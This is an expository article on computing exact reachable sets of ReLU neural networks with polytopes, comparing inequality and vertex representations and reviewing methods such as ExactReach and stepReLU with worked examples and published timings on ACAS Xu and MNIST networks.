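# Halfspaces or vertices: the cost of computing exact reachable sets of ReLU networks with polytopes

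## ReLU layers, reachable sets and the two ways to write a polytope

A neural network is a function that turns an input vector into an output vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the bias) and then applies a nonlinear function, the activation, to every coordinate. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces all others with zero. Engineers have built networks of this kind for aircraft collision avoidance, driving and medical diagnosis, where a wrong output can do real harm. Testing can't rule out wrong outputs, because it covers only finitely many of the infinitely many inputs a network accepts. Neural network verification tries to prove statements about every input in a given set.

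Reachability analysis takes a whole set of inputs and computes the set of all outputs the network can give for them. If the inputs form a polytope (a bounded convex set with flat sides, in any number of dimensions), then the outputs of a ReLU network form a finite union of polytopes, which a computer can in principle work out layer by layer. The difficulty is that a polytope can be stored as a list of inequalities or a list of corner points, and a step that is fast in one form can be infeasible in the other.

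### The network and its reachable set

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write layer $i$ of a network as a map from a vector $z_{i-1}$ to a vector $z_i$. With ReLU as the activation it reads

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the bias, and $z_0$ is the input $x$ of the whole network. (The last layer often leaves out the ReLU.) Chaining the layers gives one function $f$. Each coordinate of a layer belongs to one neuron, and the neuron's input is its coordinate of $W_i z_{i-1} + b_i$, the number before ReLU acts on it. A neuron is active if its input is positive, in which case the number passes through unchanged. It is inactive if its input is zero or negative, and then it gives zero.

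The reachable set for a set of inputs $X$ is everything the network can output on it:

$$R = \{\, f(x) : x \in X \,\}.$$

A method is exact if the set it computes equals $R$. Many verifiers instead compute a larger, simpler set that contains $R$. That is often enough to prove a network safe, but it can leave its safety undecided, as the example below shows.

Safety has to be specified separately from the network. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, define a safety property as a set of inputs and a set $U$ of unsafe outputs. The network has the property if no input in the set leads to an output in $U$. Equivalently, the reachable set $R$ and $U$ have no point in common, which is the condition Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) use in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU*. Since $R$ is a union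 of polytopes, one can check them one at a time, and the network is safe exactly when none of them intersects $U$.

Plenty of verifiers never compute $R$. They take one property and search for an input that violates it, which is less work if that one property is all anybody wants to know. The case for the whole reachable set is that $R$ does not depend on $U$. Having computed it once, one can compare it with a second unsafe set, or a twentieth, without going through the network again. Even a plain question about a classifier contains several such comparisons: if the network chooses among ten labels and the label should not change anywhere in $X$, there are nine rival labels, and each contributes its own unsafe halfspace of outputs. (A new input set is another matter. In general it needs a new computation.)

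### Three operations on a polytope

In *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) break down a ReLU layer's effect on an input polytope into an affine transformation, a division by hyperplanes and a projection.

The affine transformation applies the weights and the bias, mapping every point $z$ of the polytope to $Wz + b$. The image is also a polytope, but it may be in a space of a different dimension, because a layer can have more or fewer neurons than the one before it.

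The polytope is then cut one neuron at a time. For neuron $j$, the points with $z_j = 0$ form its activation hyperplane, and the two sides, $z_j \ge 0$ and $z_j \le 0$, are its activation halfspaces. The neuron is active on the first side and inactive on the second. If the polytope lies entirely on one side, it is not cut. If it has points strictly on both sides, the hyperplane divides it in two, and the next neuron's hyperplane may divide each part again. A layer of $k$ neurons can therefore turn one polytope into as many as $2^k$. The order of the neurons does not affect the result. Both halfspaces can include the hyperplane because $z_j$ is already zero there, so keeping $z_j$ and replacing it by zero give the same value.

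After the cuts, each part has a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, and ReLU only sets the inactive coordinates to zero. It maps $z$ to $Pz$, where $P$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. This map is a projection, a term that here covers both dropping coordinates and setting them to zero. A projection can lower a polytope's dimension. For example, a polygon in the plane becomes a line segment if one of the two neurons is inactive, and a point if both are. The affine hull of a set is the smallest point, line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that contains it. A polytope is flat if its affine hull has a lower dimension than the space it sits in.

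All three operations turn polytopes into polytopes, so Xiang and colleagues conclude that if a network's input is a union of polytopes, the output of every layer is too. The polytopes in each layer's union are the pieces of the reachable set at that layer. The network up to that layer acts as a single affine function (a matrix product plus a constant) on the inputs that lead to one piece, because each neuron so far either passes its input through for all of them or gives zero for all of them. The sets of inputs that lead to each piece correspond to the network's linear regions, the largest convex parts of the input set on which the network is one affine function.

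### An example in the plane

A layer with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show all of this. Let the inputs fill the square $[-1,1]^2$, and let the two neurons have the inputs

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2 - 1.$$

The corners of the square then move as follows:

| Corner $(x_1, x_2)$ | Image $(z_1, z_2)$ |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, −1) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, −3) |
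| (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) |

So the square becomes a diamond centred at (0, −1). The activation hyperplanes of the two neurons, here the lines $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 0$, both pass through its interior. In input space, these lines are $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 = 1$, and they divide the square into four linear regions.

After ReLU, the reachable set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), together with the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), half of which lies outside the triangle.

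This set is not convex. The input (1, 1) gives the output (2, 0), and the input (1, −1) gives (0, 1). The point halfway between those outputs is (1, 0.5). Both of its coordinates are positive, so the network could produce it only from $z = (1, 0.5)$, and solving for the input gives $x = (1.25, -0.25)$, which is outside the square. So no single polytope can equal this reachable set, even after one layer with two neurons. Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, send the same square through a layer with much less tidy weights and also get a non-convex set.

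Now suppose that an output is unsafe if $y_1 \ge 0.8$ and $y_2 \ge 0.4$. Every point of the triangle satisfies $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$, and every point of the segment has $y_2 = 0$, so neither contains an unsafe output and the network is safe. A verifier that replaced the reachable set with the smallest convex set containing it, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), could not have decided whether the network is safe, because that triangle contains the unsafe point (1, 0.5). The exact set can also be reused to check other properties. For example, it shows that $y_1$ can exceed 1.5 on the segment, as it does for the input (1, 1).

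### Inequalities or corner points

The halfspace representation, or H-representation, of a polytope is a list of linear inequalities, $Ax \le b$. Each row of $A$ together with its entry of $b$ describes one halfspace, and the polytope is what all the halfspaces have in common. The square in the example is $x_1 \le 1$, $-x_1 \le 1$, $x_2 \le 1$, $-x_2 \le 1$. The diamond also takes four inequalities:

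$$z_1 + z_2 \le 1, \quad z_1 - z_2 \le 3, \quad -z_1 + z_2 \le 1, \quad -z_1 - z_2 \le 3.$$

The vertex representation, or V-representation, is a list of points $v_1, \dots, v_n$. The polytope is their convex hull, meaning the set of all weighted averages $\lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_n v_n$ with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For the diamond, the right-hand column of the table above is such a list.

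Every polytope has both representations, and their minimum lengths depend on its faces. A face is the set of points where the polytope touches a hyperplane that has the whole polytope on one side. A face of dimension zero is a vertex, a face of dimension one is an edge, and a face of dimension one less than the polytope itself is a facet. In a polygon, the edges are the facets. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 facets. If a polytope does not lie in a hyperplane, its shortest list of inequalities has one for each facet. Its shortest list of points always has one for each vertex.

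In practice, the lists are often longer than that, because cuts and projections leave unnecessary entries. An inequality or a point is redundant if deleting it does not change the polytope. If we added $x_1 + x_2 \le 3$ to the square's inequalities, or (0, 0) to its list of corners, the new entry would be redundant.

Vertex enumeration computes a polytope's vertices from its inequalities, and facet enumeration computes the inequalities from the vertices. Facet enumeration is also called the convex hull problem, for instance in *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021). Algorithms exist for both, and the computation they require is a large part of why the choice of representation matters.

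Computations with inequalities constantly use linear programs. A linear program, or LP, is the problem of finding the largest value of a linear function $c \cdot x$ among all points $x$ with $Ax \le b$. (Changing the sign of $c$ gives the smallest value.) Algorithms solve LPs in polynomial time, so thousands of inequalities are no obstacle. Here, LPs typically find the range of a neuron's input over a polytope, with one LP for the upper end and one for the lower. For the second neuron of the example, with the four inequalities of the diamond, the largest input is 1 and the smallest is −3. Zero lies strictly between them, so the neuron's activation line cuts the diamond. Given the vertices, one needs no LP to find the range, because a linear function on a polytope always reaches its largest and smallest values at some vertex. In the example, one can read the range from the vertices' second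 coordinates, which are −1, 1, −3 and −1.

### The same shape in two very different lengths

The choice seems to matter little in the plane, because a polygon has as many edges as vertices. In three dimensions the numbers of facets and vertices can differ, and the gap can grow quickly as the dimension increases.

A box restricts each of $d$ coordinates to lie between a lower and an upper bound, so it is described by $2d$ inequalities. Each vertex takes one of the two bounds in every coordinate, so there are $2^d$ vertices. For $d = 5$, that is 10 inequalities or 32 vertices, and either list is easy to store. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, $d = 784$, and the box has 1,568 inequalities and $2^{784}$ vertices, a number with 237 digits. No computer could store that many vertices, but solving a linear program over the 1,568 inequalities is routine.

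The cross-polytope reverses the counts. It consists of the points with $|x_1| + \dots + |x_d| \le 1$, and its $2d$ vertices each have one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. Writing it without absolute values takes an inequality $\pm x_1 \pm \dots \pm x_d \le 1$ for every choice of signs, which makes $2^d$ inequalities. In two dimensions it is a diamond like the one in the example, and in three it is the octahedron, with 6 vertices and 8 facets. In 784 dimensions it has 1,568 vertices and $2^{784}$ inequalities, far too many to list.

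Both shapes arise in practice. A standard question about an image classifier is whether its label for a given image stays the same under every small change to that image. Liu and colleagues note that two of the usual ways to measure "small" lead to linear constraints. The set of allowed images is a box if we limit the largest change to any pixel, and a cross-polytope if we limit the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

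A flat polytope, one with fewer dimensions than the space it lies in, usually takes less space to store as vertices than as inequalities. A triangle in 784-dimensional space needs only three points. Describing it with inequalities takes 782 equations to fix its plane, each written as two opposite inequalities, plus three inequalities for its sides, which makes 1,567 in total. ReLU networks often produce flat polytopes, both when inactive coordinates become zero and when a layer has more neurons than inputs. For example, a square sent into a layer of 50 neurons is still two-dimensional but now lies in a 50-dimensional space. In *SyReNN*, a paper on a tool for two-dimensional input sets, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) similarly note that inequalities can take less space for common shapes, while vertices usually take far less for a low-dimensional polytope in a high-dimensional space.

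Each form also makes different operations easier. Sotoudeh and Thakur find that cutting is generally more efficient with inequalities and applying affine maps is more efficient with vertices. Müller and colleagues describe a similar split, with intersections easier using inequalities and convex hulls easier using vertices. In the table below, "easy" means no more than one pass over the stored list. "Harder" ranges from solving a single linear program to methods such as Fourier–Motzkin elimination (a classical way to remove a variable from a system of inequalities), which can make the list grow enormously. Even an easy operation can take a huge amount of computation if the list is long. For example, applying the weights to every vertex of the image box would take $2^{784}$ matrix multiplications.

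| Operation | With inequalities | With vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Apply weights and bias | harder in general | easy |
| Cut at an activation hyperplane | easy | harder in general |
| Set inactive coordinates to zero | harder | easy |
| Find the range of a neuron's input | harder (two LPs) | easy |
| Test whether a point belongs to the polytope | easy | harder (one LP) |
| Intersect two polytopes | easy | harder |
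| Take the convex hull of two polytopes | harder | easy |

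## The first exact methods: passing unions of polytopes through the layers

### Polyhedra in rule extraction

Researchers were already passing polyhedra through neural networks in the 1990s, to explain the networks rather than to prove them safe. A polyhedron is the solution set of finitely many linear inequalities, and a bounded polyhedron is called a polytope. Critics complained that people could not understand how a trained network arrived at its outputs. One remedy was rule extraction, which derives statements from the network such as "if the inputs lie in this set, then the output lies in that set".

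The simplest sets to work with are ranges. Thrun's validity interval analysis finds if-then rules by propagating ranges of values through the network. The ranges for all the neurons together form a box, which can't represent dependencies between neurons. In the earlier example of the square, the inputs of the two neurons range over [−2, 2] and [−3, 1]. The box with those sides contains the point (2, 1), but no input in the square produces it, because $z_1 + z_2$ never exceeds 1.

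Polyhedra can express such dependencies. Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, treated rule extraction as the inversion problem of finding the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. The method therefore propagates unions of polyhedra from the network's output to its input.

Inequalities are well suited to working backwards because no coordinates have to be eliminated. The output of an affine step $y = Wz + \theta$ satisfies $Cy \le d$ exactly when $CWz \le d - C\theta$, so matrix multiplication gives the new constraints. For a ReLU step, one replaces $y$ with $Pz$ for each pattern of active and inactive neurons and adds the pattern's sign conditions. However, the number of patterns is as much of a problem backwards as forwards, and the result applies to only one set of outputs, so a second unsafe set needs a second computation.

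This backward procedure would be exact for a ReLU network. Maire makes a slightly weaker claim, that the fidelity of the rules (how closely they agree with the network) can be made as high as one likes. That sounds like an approximation with an adjustable error, which any method based on flat-sided sets would need for a network with smooth activation functions.

Melnik and Pollack (1999) also worked back to the inputs, for networks of threshold neurons, which output one of two values depending on whether their input exceeds a threshold. Their Decision Intersection Boundary Algorithm finds the regions of the input space that correspond to the different outputs, and they tried it on networks for recognising vowels and for predicting the direction of the S&P 500. Hyperplanes bound these regions, so polytopes can describe them exactly. The forward reachable set of a threshold network is a finite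 set of points, so only the input regions need polytopes.

### One layer, pattern by pattern

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) worked forwards through the layers to compute the exact reachable set of a ReLU network as a union of polytopes. Liu and colleagues call this method ExactReach in their survey. It stores each polytope as a list of inequalities and handles the polytopes in a union independently, so it is enough to follow one polytope through one layer.

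Let the polytope be $\{x : Ax \le b\}$, and let the layer have $n$ neurons with weights $W$ and bias $\theta$. Xiang and colleagues sort the layer's $2^n$ patterns of active and inactive neurons into three cases.

If all neurons are active, ReLU changes nothing. The inputs in this case satisfy $Ax \le b$ and $Wx + \theta > 0$, and their outputs are $Wx + \theta$.

If all neurons are inactive, every output is the zero vector, so the method only has to check whether any input satisfies both $Ax \le b$ and $Wx + \theta \le 0$. If one does, it adds the point 0 to the reachable set.

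The remaining $2^n - 2$ patterns are mixed. For each of them, let $P$ again be the diagonal matrix that sets the inactive coordinates to zero. The inputs that produce the pattern are the solutions of

$$\begin{bmatrix} A \\ (I-P)W \\ -PW \end{bmatrix} x \;\le\; \begin{bmatrix} b \\ -(I-P)\theta \\ P\theta \end{bmatrix}.$$

The top block keeps $x$ in the original polytope. The middle block requires the inactive neurons to have inputs of at most zero, and the bottom block requires the active neurons to have inputs of at least zero. The two lower blocks have $2n$ rows in total, but half of them are just $0 \le 0$, so each pattern adds $n$ nontrivial inequalities. The method cuts the polytope by appending these inequalities to the old ones, which requires no computation.

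Many of these systems have no solution, which means no input in the polytope produces the pattern. A linear program can detect this, and the method then drops the pattern. For a pattern that occurs, the outputs are the points $P(Wx + \theta)$. The union of the outputs over all patterns is the reachable set of the layer, and each polytope in it becomes an input polytope for the next layer.

For the square $[-1,1]^2$ and the two neurons $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2 - 1$, all four patterns occur:

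| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Corners of the part of the square | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (0.5, −0.5), (1, −1), (1, 0) | triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| active | inactive | (−1, 1), (0.5, −0.5), (1, 0), (1, 1) | segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
| inactive | active | (0, −1), (1, −1), (0.5, −0.5) | segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) |
| inactive | inactive | (−1, −1), (0, −1), (0.5, −0.5), (−1, 1) | point (0, 0) |

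Even this small example produces redundant inequalities and redundant sets. The part of the square in the second row has only four sides but six inequalities, four from the square and two from the neurons. The output segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) is a side of the triangle, and the point (0, 0) is one of its corners. The triangle and the longer segment therefore make up the whole reachable set, but ExactReach passes all four sets to the next layer.

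### The experiment with 1,250 pieces

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on one network with random weights, 3 inputs, 7 hidden layers of 7 ReLU neurons each, and 2 outputs without ReLU. The input set was the cube $[-1,1]^3$. They ran it in Matlab with the Multi-Parametric Toolbox 3.0 (MPT), a library for computing with polytopes, on a 1.6 GHz personal computer with 4 GB of memory.

The reachable set had 20 pieces after the first hidden layer and 1,250 after the last. The paper's general upper bound multiplies the number of input polytopes by $2^n$ for every layer of $n$ neurons, which gives $2^{49}$ here, or about 560 trillion. The actual number is much smaller because most activation patterns correspond to empty regions. For example, seven neurons have 128 possible patterns, but seven planes divide three-dimensional space into at most 64 regions.

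The number of pieces understates the work, because the method also has to examine the empty patterns. For each polytope that enters a layer of 7 neurons, it examines 128 patterns. One polytope entered the first layer and at least 20 entered each of the other six, so the program examined at least 15,488 patterns, and presumably many more in the deeper layers.

The whole computation took 1,238 seconds. Different patterns don't depend on each other, so they can be processed in parallel. Running them on 4 cores cut the time to 705 seconds, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

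To check the result, they computed the outputs for 8,000 points on a regular grid in the cube, and all 8,000 lay in the reachable set. (They give the grid spacing as 0.05, but 8,000 points means 20 along each side, which fits a spacing of 0.1.) This check can reveal outputs missing from the computed set but can't show whether the set is too large, so that part of the claim of exactness depends on the derivation and the toolbox.

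The reachable set was also checked against two unsafe regions, each a square of side 2 in the output plane. It did not intersect the square centred at (0, 0), so the network was safe with respect to that square, but it did intersect the one centred at (0, 5). The check tests whether the inequalities of each piece have a common solution with those of the unsafe region, which takes at most 1,250 small linear programs per region.

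### A missing matrix in the printed formula

The ExactReach paper's formula for the mixed patterns is wrong. The text correctly derives the outputs as $Px$ for a plain ReLU function, and the drawing correctly shows them as segments on the coordinate axes, but the formula that follows omits the matrix $P$ and gives $y = x$. The two theorems about unions of polytopes contain the same error, giving $Wx + \theta$ for a full layer instead of $P(Wx + \theta)$.

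The input (−1, 1) to a plain two-coordinate ReLU function shows the difference. The first coordinate is inactive and the second is active, so ReLU gives (0, 1). The printed formula keeps (−1, 1) because its signs match the activation pattern, but no ReLU function can output a negative coordinate.

The program used in the experiment probably did include the zeroing. Without it, the computed set would contain impossible points and lack real ones. In the example of the square, the input (1, 1) has the output (2, 0), but the printed formula would leave the point at (2, −1), and the computed set would not contain (2, 0). Repeated over seven layers, this error would most likely have left some of the 8,000 sampled outputs outside the computed set.

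The omission hides the step that is hardest to do with inequalities. Suppose a layer has as many neurons as inputs and $W$ is invertible. Without $P$, one could solve for the input, $x = W^{-1}(y - \theta)$, and substitute this into $Ax \le b$ to get the inequalities for the output directly. But a mixed pattern has at least one inactive neuron, so $P$ has a zero on its diagonal and $PW$ has no inverse. The output is then a projection of the polytope, and finding its inequalities requires eliminating the inactive coordinates from the system. Xiang and colleagues leave the projection to existing polytope software and do not report how long it took.

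A follow-up paper, *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018), has the same omission. The zeroing matrix appears in an intermediate equation but not in the theorem or the formulas that the algorithm uses.

That paper puts the ReLU network in a control loop. The network reads the state of a system and outputs a control signal, the system moves to a new state, and the loop repeats. The paper finds the exact computation intractable over long periods because each time step sends every polytope of states through the network again and can split it into many more. It therefore replaces the union at each step with its convex hull, which leaves one polytope per step but makes the set larger than the true one.

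Their example was a system with two state variables and a random network with four hidden neurons. Over 5 time steps, the enlarged set did not overlap the unsafe region, which proved the system safe for that period. Over 10 steps the two overlapped, so the result was inconclusive, although none of 400 simulated trajectories entered the unsafe region.

The authors call the version without convex hulls exact. It is exact only if the computation keeps track of which state led to which control signal, since the next state depends on both. The network's output set does not contain that information. Combining every state in a polytope with every possible control signal would produce next states that can't occur.

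### One neuron at a time

Testing all $2^n$ patterns for emptiness is feasible for a layer of 7 neurons but not for one of 50. A single polytope entering a 50-neuron layer has about $10^{15}$ patterns, and testing them all would take more than 35 years at a million linear programs per second.

In 2019, Tran, Musau and colleagues, in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, avoided this by applying ReLU to one coordinate at a time. They call the operation stepReLU and released it in NNV, a Matlab toolbox that uses the polytope library of MPT. Their method first applies the weights and bias to the polytope. It then finds the smallest and largest value of each neuron's input by linear programming, and what happens next depends on this range:

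- If the smallest value is at least zero, the neuron is active everywhere and the method skips it.
- If the largest value is negative, the neuron is inactive everywhere. The method sets its coordinate to zero without cutting anything.
- If the range contains values on both sides of zero, the method cuts the polytope at the activation hyperplane, keeps the active half as it is and projects the inactive half onto the hyperplane. If the projected half lies inside the active half, the method deletes it.

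(The paper's pseudocode has a misprint in the condition for the last case. The largest value should be above zero, not at most zero.) The resulting polytopes then go to the next neuron.

In the example, the square has become a diamond on which the first neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so stepReLU cuts the diamond along the vertical line $z_1 = 0$. The active half is the triangle with corners (0, 1), (2, −1) and (0, −3). The inactive half projects onto the segment from (0, −3) to (0, 1), which is a side of that triangle, so the method deletes the segment and passes only the triangle to the second neuron.

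The second cut, along $z_2 = 0$, leaves the small triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the active side. The inactive side projects onto the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), which extends beyond the small triangle and so remains a separate piece. The result has two pieces, compared with four from ExactReach.

Skipping empty patterns saves much more in a wide layer. If no input makes the first two neurons active together, stepReLU finds an empty set after the second neuron and skips the $2^{n-2}$ patterns that begin this way. If $r$ of the layer's patterns occur, there are at most $r$ non-empty parts after each neuron, because every part leads to at least one of these patterns. The layer therefore needs at most $nr$ steps. With 50 neurons and 100 occurring patterns, stepReLU needs at most 5,000 steps, while ExactReach would have to test about $10^{15}$ patterns.

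This count assumes that the program detects every empty part. The published version computes the ranges once for each polytope that enters the layer and uses them for all the parts cut from it. The ranges remain valid, since setting one coordinate to zero does not change the others. But a part may lie on one side of a hyperplane that cuts the whole polytope, and the method then cuts the part unnecessarily and gets one empty half. The containment test removes an empty inactive half, because the empty set is a subset of every set, but the pseudocode does not mention the case of an empty active half.

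A small network in the paper illustrates both effects. Its inputs fill the square $[0,2]^2$, and its hidden layer has three neurons with the inputs $2x_1 + 0.5$, $x_1 - x_2 - 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$. Four of the eight patterns are impossible because the first neuron is always active. Another is empty because $x_1$ can't be at least $x_2 + 1$ while $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 0.5. Of the remaining three, the containment test deletes the output of the pattern in which the second and third neurons are both inactive. This leaves the two polytopes that Tran and colleagues report as the layer's exact reachable set.

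### Timings on collision avoidance and digits

The main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each network has 5 inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons, and 5 outputs that score the possible advisories. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score. Tran and colleagues checked two properties. Both require that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is directly ahead. In property 1 the other aircraft is approaching, and in property 2 it is moving away at a lower speed than one's own aircraft. They proved all six cases safe, running the computations on 4 cores.

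| Property | Network | Pieces in the reachable set | stepReLU operations saved | Computing the set (s) | Checking safety (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2_4 | 345 | 6,599 | 4,635.7 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2_9 | 188 | 3,193 | 2,135.5 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 5_9 | 107 | 2,489 | 1,036.1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2_9 | 16 | 436 | 248.8 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3_8 | 295 | 3,975 | 3,281.5 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 5_7 | 34 | 1,838 | 522.0 | 0.73 |

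Computing the reachable set took between 4 and 77 minutes, while comparing it with an unsafe set took less than 3 seconds, so checking a second property on the same inputs takes little extra time. An example is the check of network 2_9 against an additional unsafe region, a narrow band of values for two of the scores. Sherlock, a tool that computes a range for each output separately, could not rule this region out because it lay inside the product of the ranges, but the exact reachable set did not intersect it.

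Tran and colleagues also tested networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images. They let an attacker change 7 pixels by up to 0.7 each, so the input set was a seven-dimensional box in 784-dimensional space. Each network has one output, which should stay close to 1 for an image of the digit one. On a single core, the exact method took 244 seconds for a network with 141 neurons in 6 layers and 685 seconds for one with 250 neurons in 5 layers. The output stayed within [0.9099, 0.9561] for the first network and [0.9901, 0.9934] for the second, so both were robust to the attack.

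The exact method did not finish within the 10-minute limit on a third network, which had 1,000 neurons in only 2 layers. (The limit can't have applied to the 250-neuron network, whose time on one core exceeds it.) The paper's fastest approximation replaces the set at every layer with a box. It took about 0.005 seconds on the 141-neuron network, but it gave an output range of [0, 10.22], which is too wide to prove anything about robustness.

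Parallel computing saved less time than claimed in the paper's introduction, which describes computation time as falling linearly with the number of cores. In the digit experiments, going from one core to four reduced the time by 42% for the 141-neuron network and by 67% for the 250-neuron network. Perfect scaling would have reduced it by 75%.

### Explanations for the running time

Tran and colleagues attribute the running time to the number of polytopes and the length of their inequality lists. In their experiments, the last two layers usually took more than half of the total time. By then, many polytopes enter each layer, and every earlier cut has added an inequality. Computing the last layer approximately, with boxes, usually saved about 30% of the time. Tran and colleagues do not mention conversions between inequalities and vertices as a cause of the running time.

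Yang and colleagues, including Tran, gave that explanation a year later, when they introduced their method based on face lattices. They wrote that earlier methods represent polytopes as inequalities to cut them and as vertices to apply affine maps, so they have to convert between the two by vertex enumeration and facet enumeration, both of which require a lot of computation. They also criticised these methods for repeatedly testing whether polytopes are empty.

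The published timings do not show how much each of these factors contributes, but they suggest that running time depends on more than the number of pieces. ExactReach took about 1 second for each piece of its final set, on one core of a modest computer and with layers of 7 neurons. The stepReLU method took between 10 and 16 seconds per piece on ACAS Xu, using 4 cores of a faster machine, with layers of 50 neurons. Property 2 on network 2_9 took more than 4 minutes for a set of just 16 pieces. The number of final pieces is an imperfect measure of work, since the program also spends time on parts that it later deletes. Longer lists of inequalities could explain some of the difference, as could projections and conversions in 50 dimensions. Members of the same group soon had an alternative. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, represents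 high-dimensional polytopes as star sets, which need no conversions.

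## Cutting a polytope at a neuron's activation hyperplane

ExactReach and stepReLU both store polytopes as inequalities, so a cut only adds one inequality to the description of each half. The computation goes into checking whether the hyperplane cuts the polytope. If the polytope is stored as vertices, checking the sign of the neuron's input at each vertex is enough, but each half then needs new vertices where the hyperplane crosses the polytope's edges.

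### With inequalities

Let the polytope be $P = \{z : Az \le b\}$, and let $s(z)$ be the neuron's input at the point $z$. (After the weights and bias, $s(z)$ is simply the coordinate $z_j$.) Two linear programs find its least and greatest values on $P$:

$$\ell = \min_{Az \le b} s(z), \qquad u = \max_{Az \le b} s(z).$$

The hyperplane $s(z) = 0$ cuts $P$ into two proper parts exactly when $\ell < 0 < u$. The active and inactive halves are then

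$$P^+ = \{z : Az \le b,\; -s(z) \le 0\}, \qquad P^- = \{z : Az \le b,\; s(z) \le 0\}.$$

One of the two linear programs is often unnecessary. If a point of $P$ where $s$ is positive is already known, then $u$ is positive too, and only $\ell$ has to be computed. Such points are easy to find because every linear program solved for an earlier neuron returns a point of the polytope as well as a value.

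Interval bounds can save both programs. Suppose each coordinate $x_k$ of the previous layer lies between $l_k$ and $u_k$, and the neuron's input is $w \cdot x + \beta$. Then

$$w \cdot x + \beta \;\ge\; \beta + \sum_{w_k > 0} w_k l_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} w_k u_k,$$

and exchanging $l_k$ and $u_k$ gives the upper bound. This takes one pass over the weights. The resulting interval contains the true range, so if it lies on one side of zero, the neuron needs no linear program. If it contains zero, the question stays open. For instance, the diamond of the earlier example lies in the box $[-2,2] \times [-3,1]$. If a neuron had the input $z_1 + z_2 - 4$, the box would limit it to at most −1, and the neuron would be inactive on the whole diamond. For the input $z_1 + z_2 - 2$, the box allows anything from −7 to 1. A linear program finds that the true maximum is −1, since $z_1 + z_2$ never exceeds 1 on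 the diamond, so this neuron is inactive as well.

A piece that reaches the end of an ACAS Xu network has passed 300 hidden neurons and required up to 600 linear programs, although pieces share the programs solved before they separated. Yang and colleagues also criticise star sets for needing optimisation to find which hyperplanes cut a set.

The number of inequalities also grows, because each cut adds one and removes none. The input box of an ACAS Xu network has 10 inequalities. If 100 hyperplanes cut the sets that lead to a final piece, that piece has 100 more (ignoring the effect of projections), and every later linear program must include them. The method of Xiang and colleagues would add 300, including inequalities for neurons whose hyperplanes miss the polytope. Many of these inequalities are redundant, but identifying them requires solving more linear programs.

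### With vertices

The signs of $s$ at the vertices show whether the hyperplane cuts the polytope, because $s$ takes its maximum and minimum at vertices. Yang and colleagues call a vertex positive, negative or zero by the sign of $s$ there. If the polytope has both positive and negative vertices, the hyperplane cuts it. If it has no negative vertices, the neuron can be treated as active everywhere in the polytope, and if it has no positive ones, as inactive everywhere. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same rule to networks that process images, again to avoid optimisation.

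When there is a cut, the active half keeps the positive and zero vertices, the inactive half keeps the negative and zero ones, and both halves need the new vertices on the hyperplane. There is one on every edge that has a positive end $v$ and a negative end $w$. Because $s$ changes at a constant rate along the edge, it reaches zero at

$$p = v + \frac{s(v)}{s(v) - s(w)}\,(w - v).$$

The fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the worked example of Zago and colleagues, an edge runs from (−0.988, 1.453) to (1.596, 0.102), and the neuron's input is the first coordinate. The fraction is 0.382 and the crossing point is (0, 0.936). (The formula works equally well with the negative end first.)

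New vertices can arise only on the polytope's edges. Any point of the polytope that is not on an edge lies in the interior of a face of dimension two or more. If the hyperplane passes through such a point, it also contains a short segment of that face with the point in the middle, so the point cannot be a vertex.

The formula also gives a point for a positive and a negative vertex that do *not* share an edge. That point already belongs to both halves, so listing it is redundant but doesn't change either set. A method that ignored edges would therefore still compute the right halves, but its lists of points would grow far too quickly. To avoid this, the method has to identify which vertices share an edge.

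In two dimensions, it is easy to find which vertices share an edge. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, store a polygon's vertices in counter-clockwise order, so neighbours in the list are exactly the pairs that share an edge. They search the list for the two places where the sign of the neuron's pre-activation changes and compute a crossing point at each. In three or more dimensions, the vertices have no such order.

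### Testing whether two vertices share an edge

The standard tests are part of the double description method, which computes a polytope's vertices by adding its inequalities one at a time. The algorithm makes a cut with each inequality and discards one side. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (2024), a game theory paper, adapts this step to keep both sides, which are also needed for a ReLU neuron.

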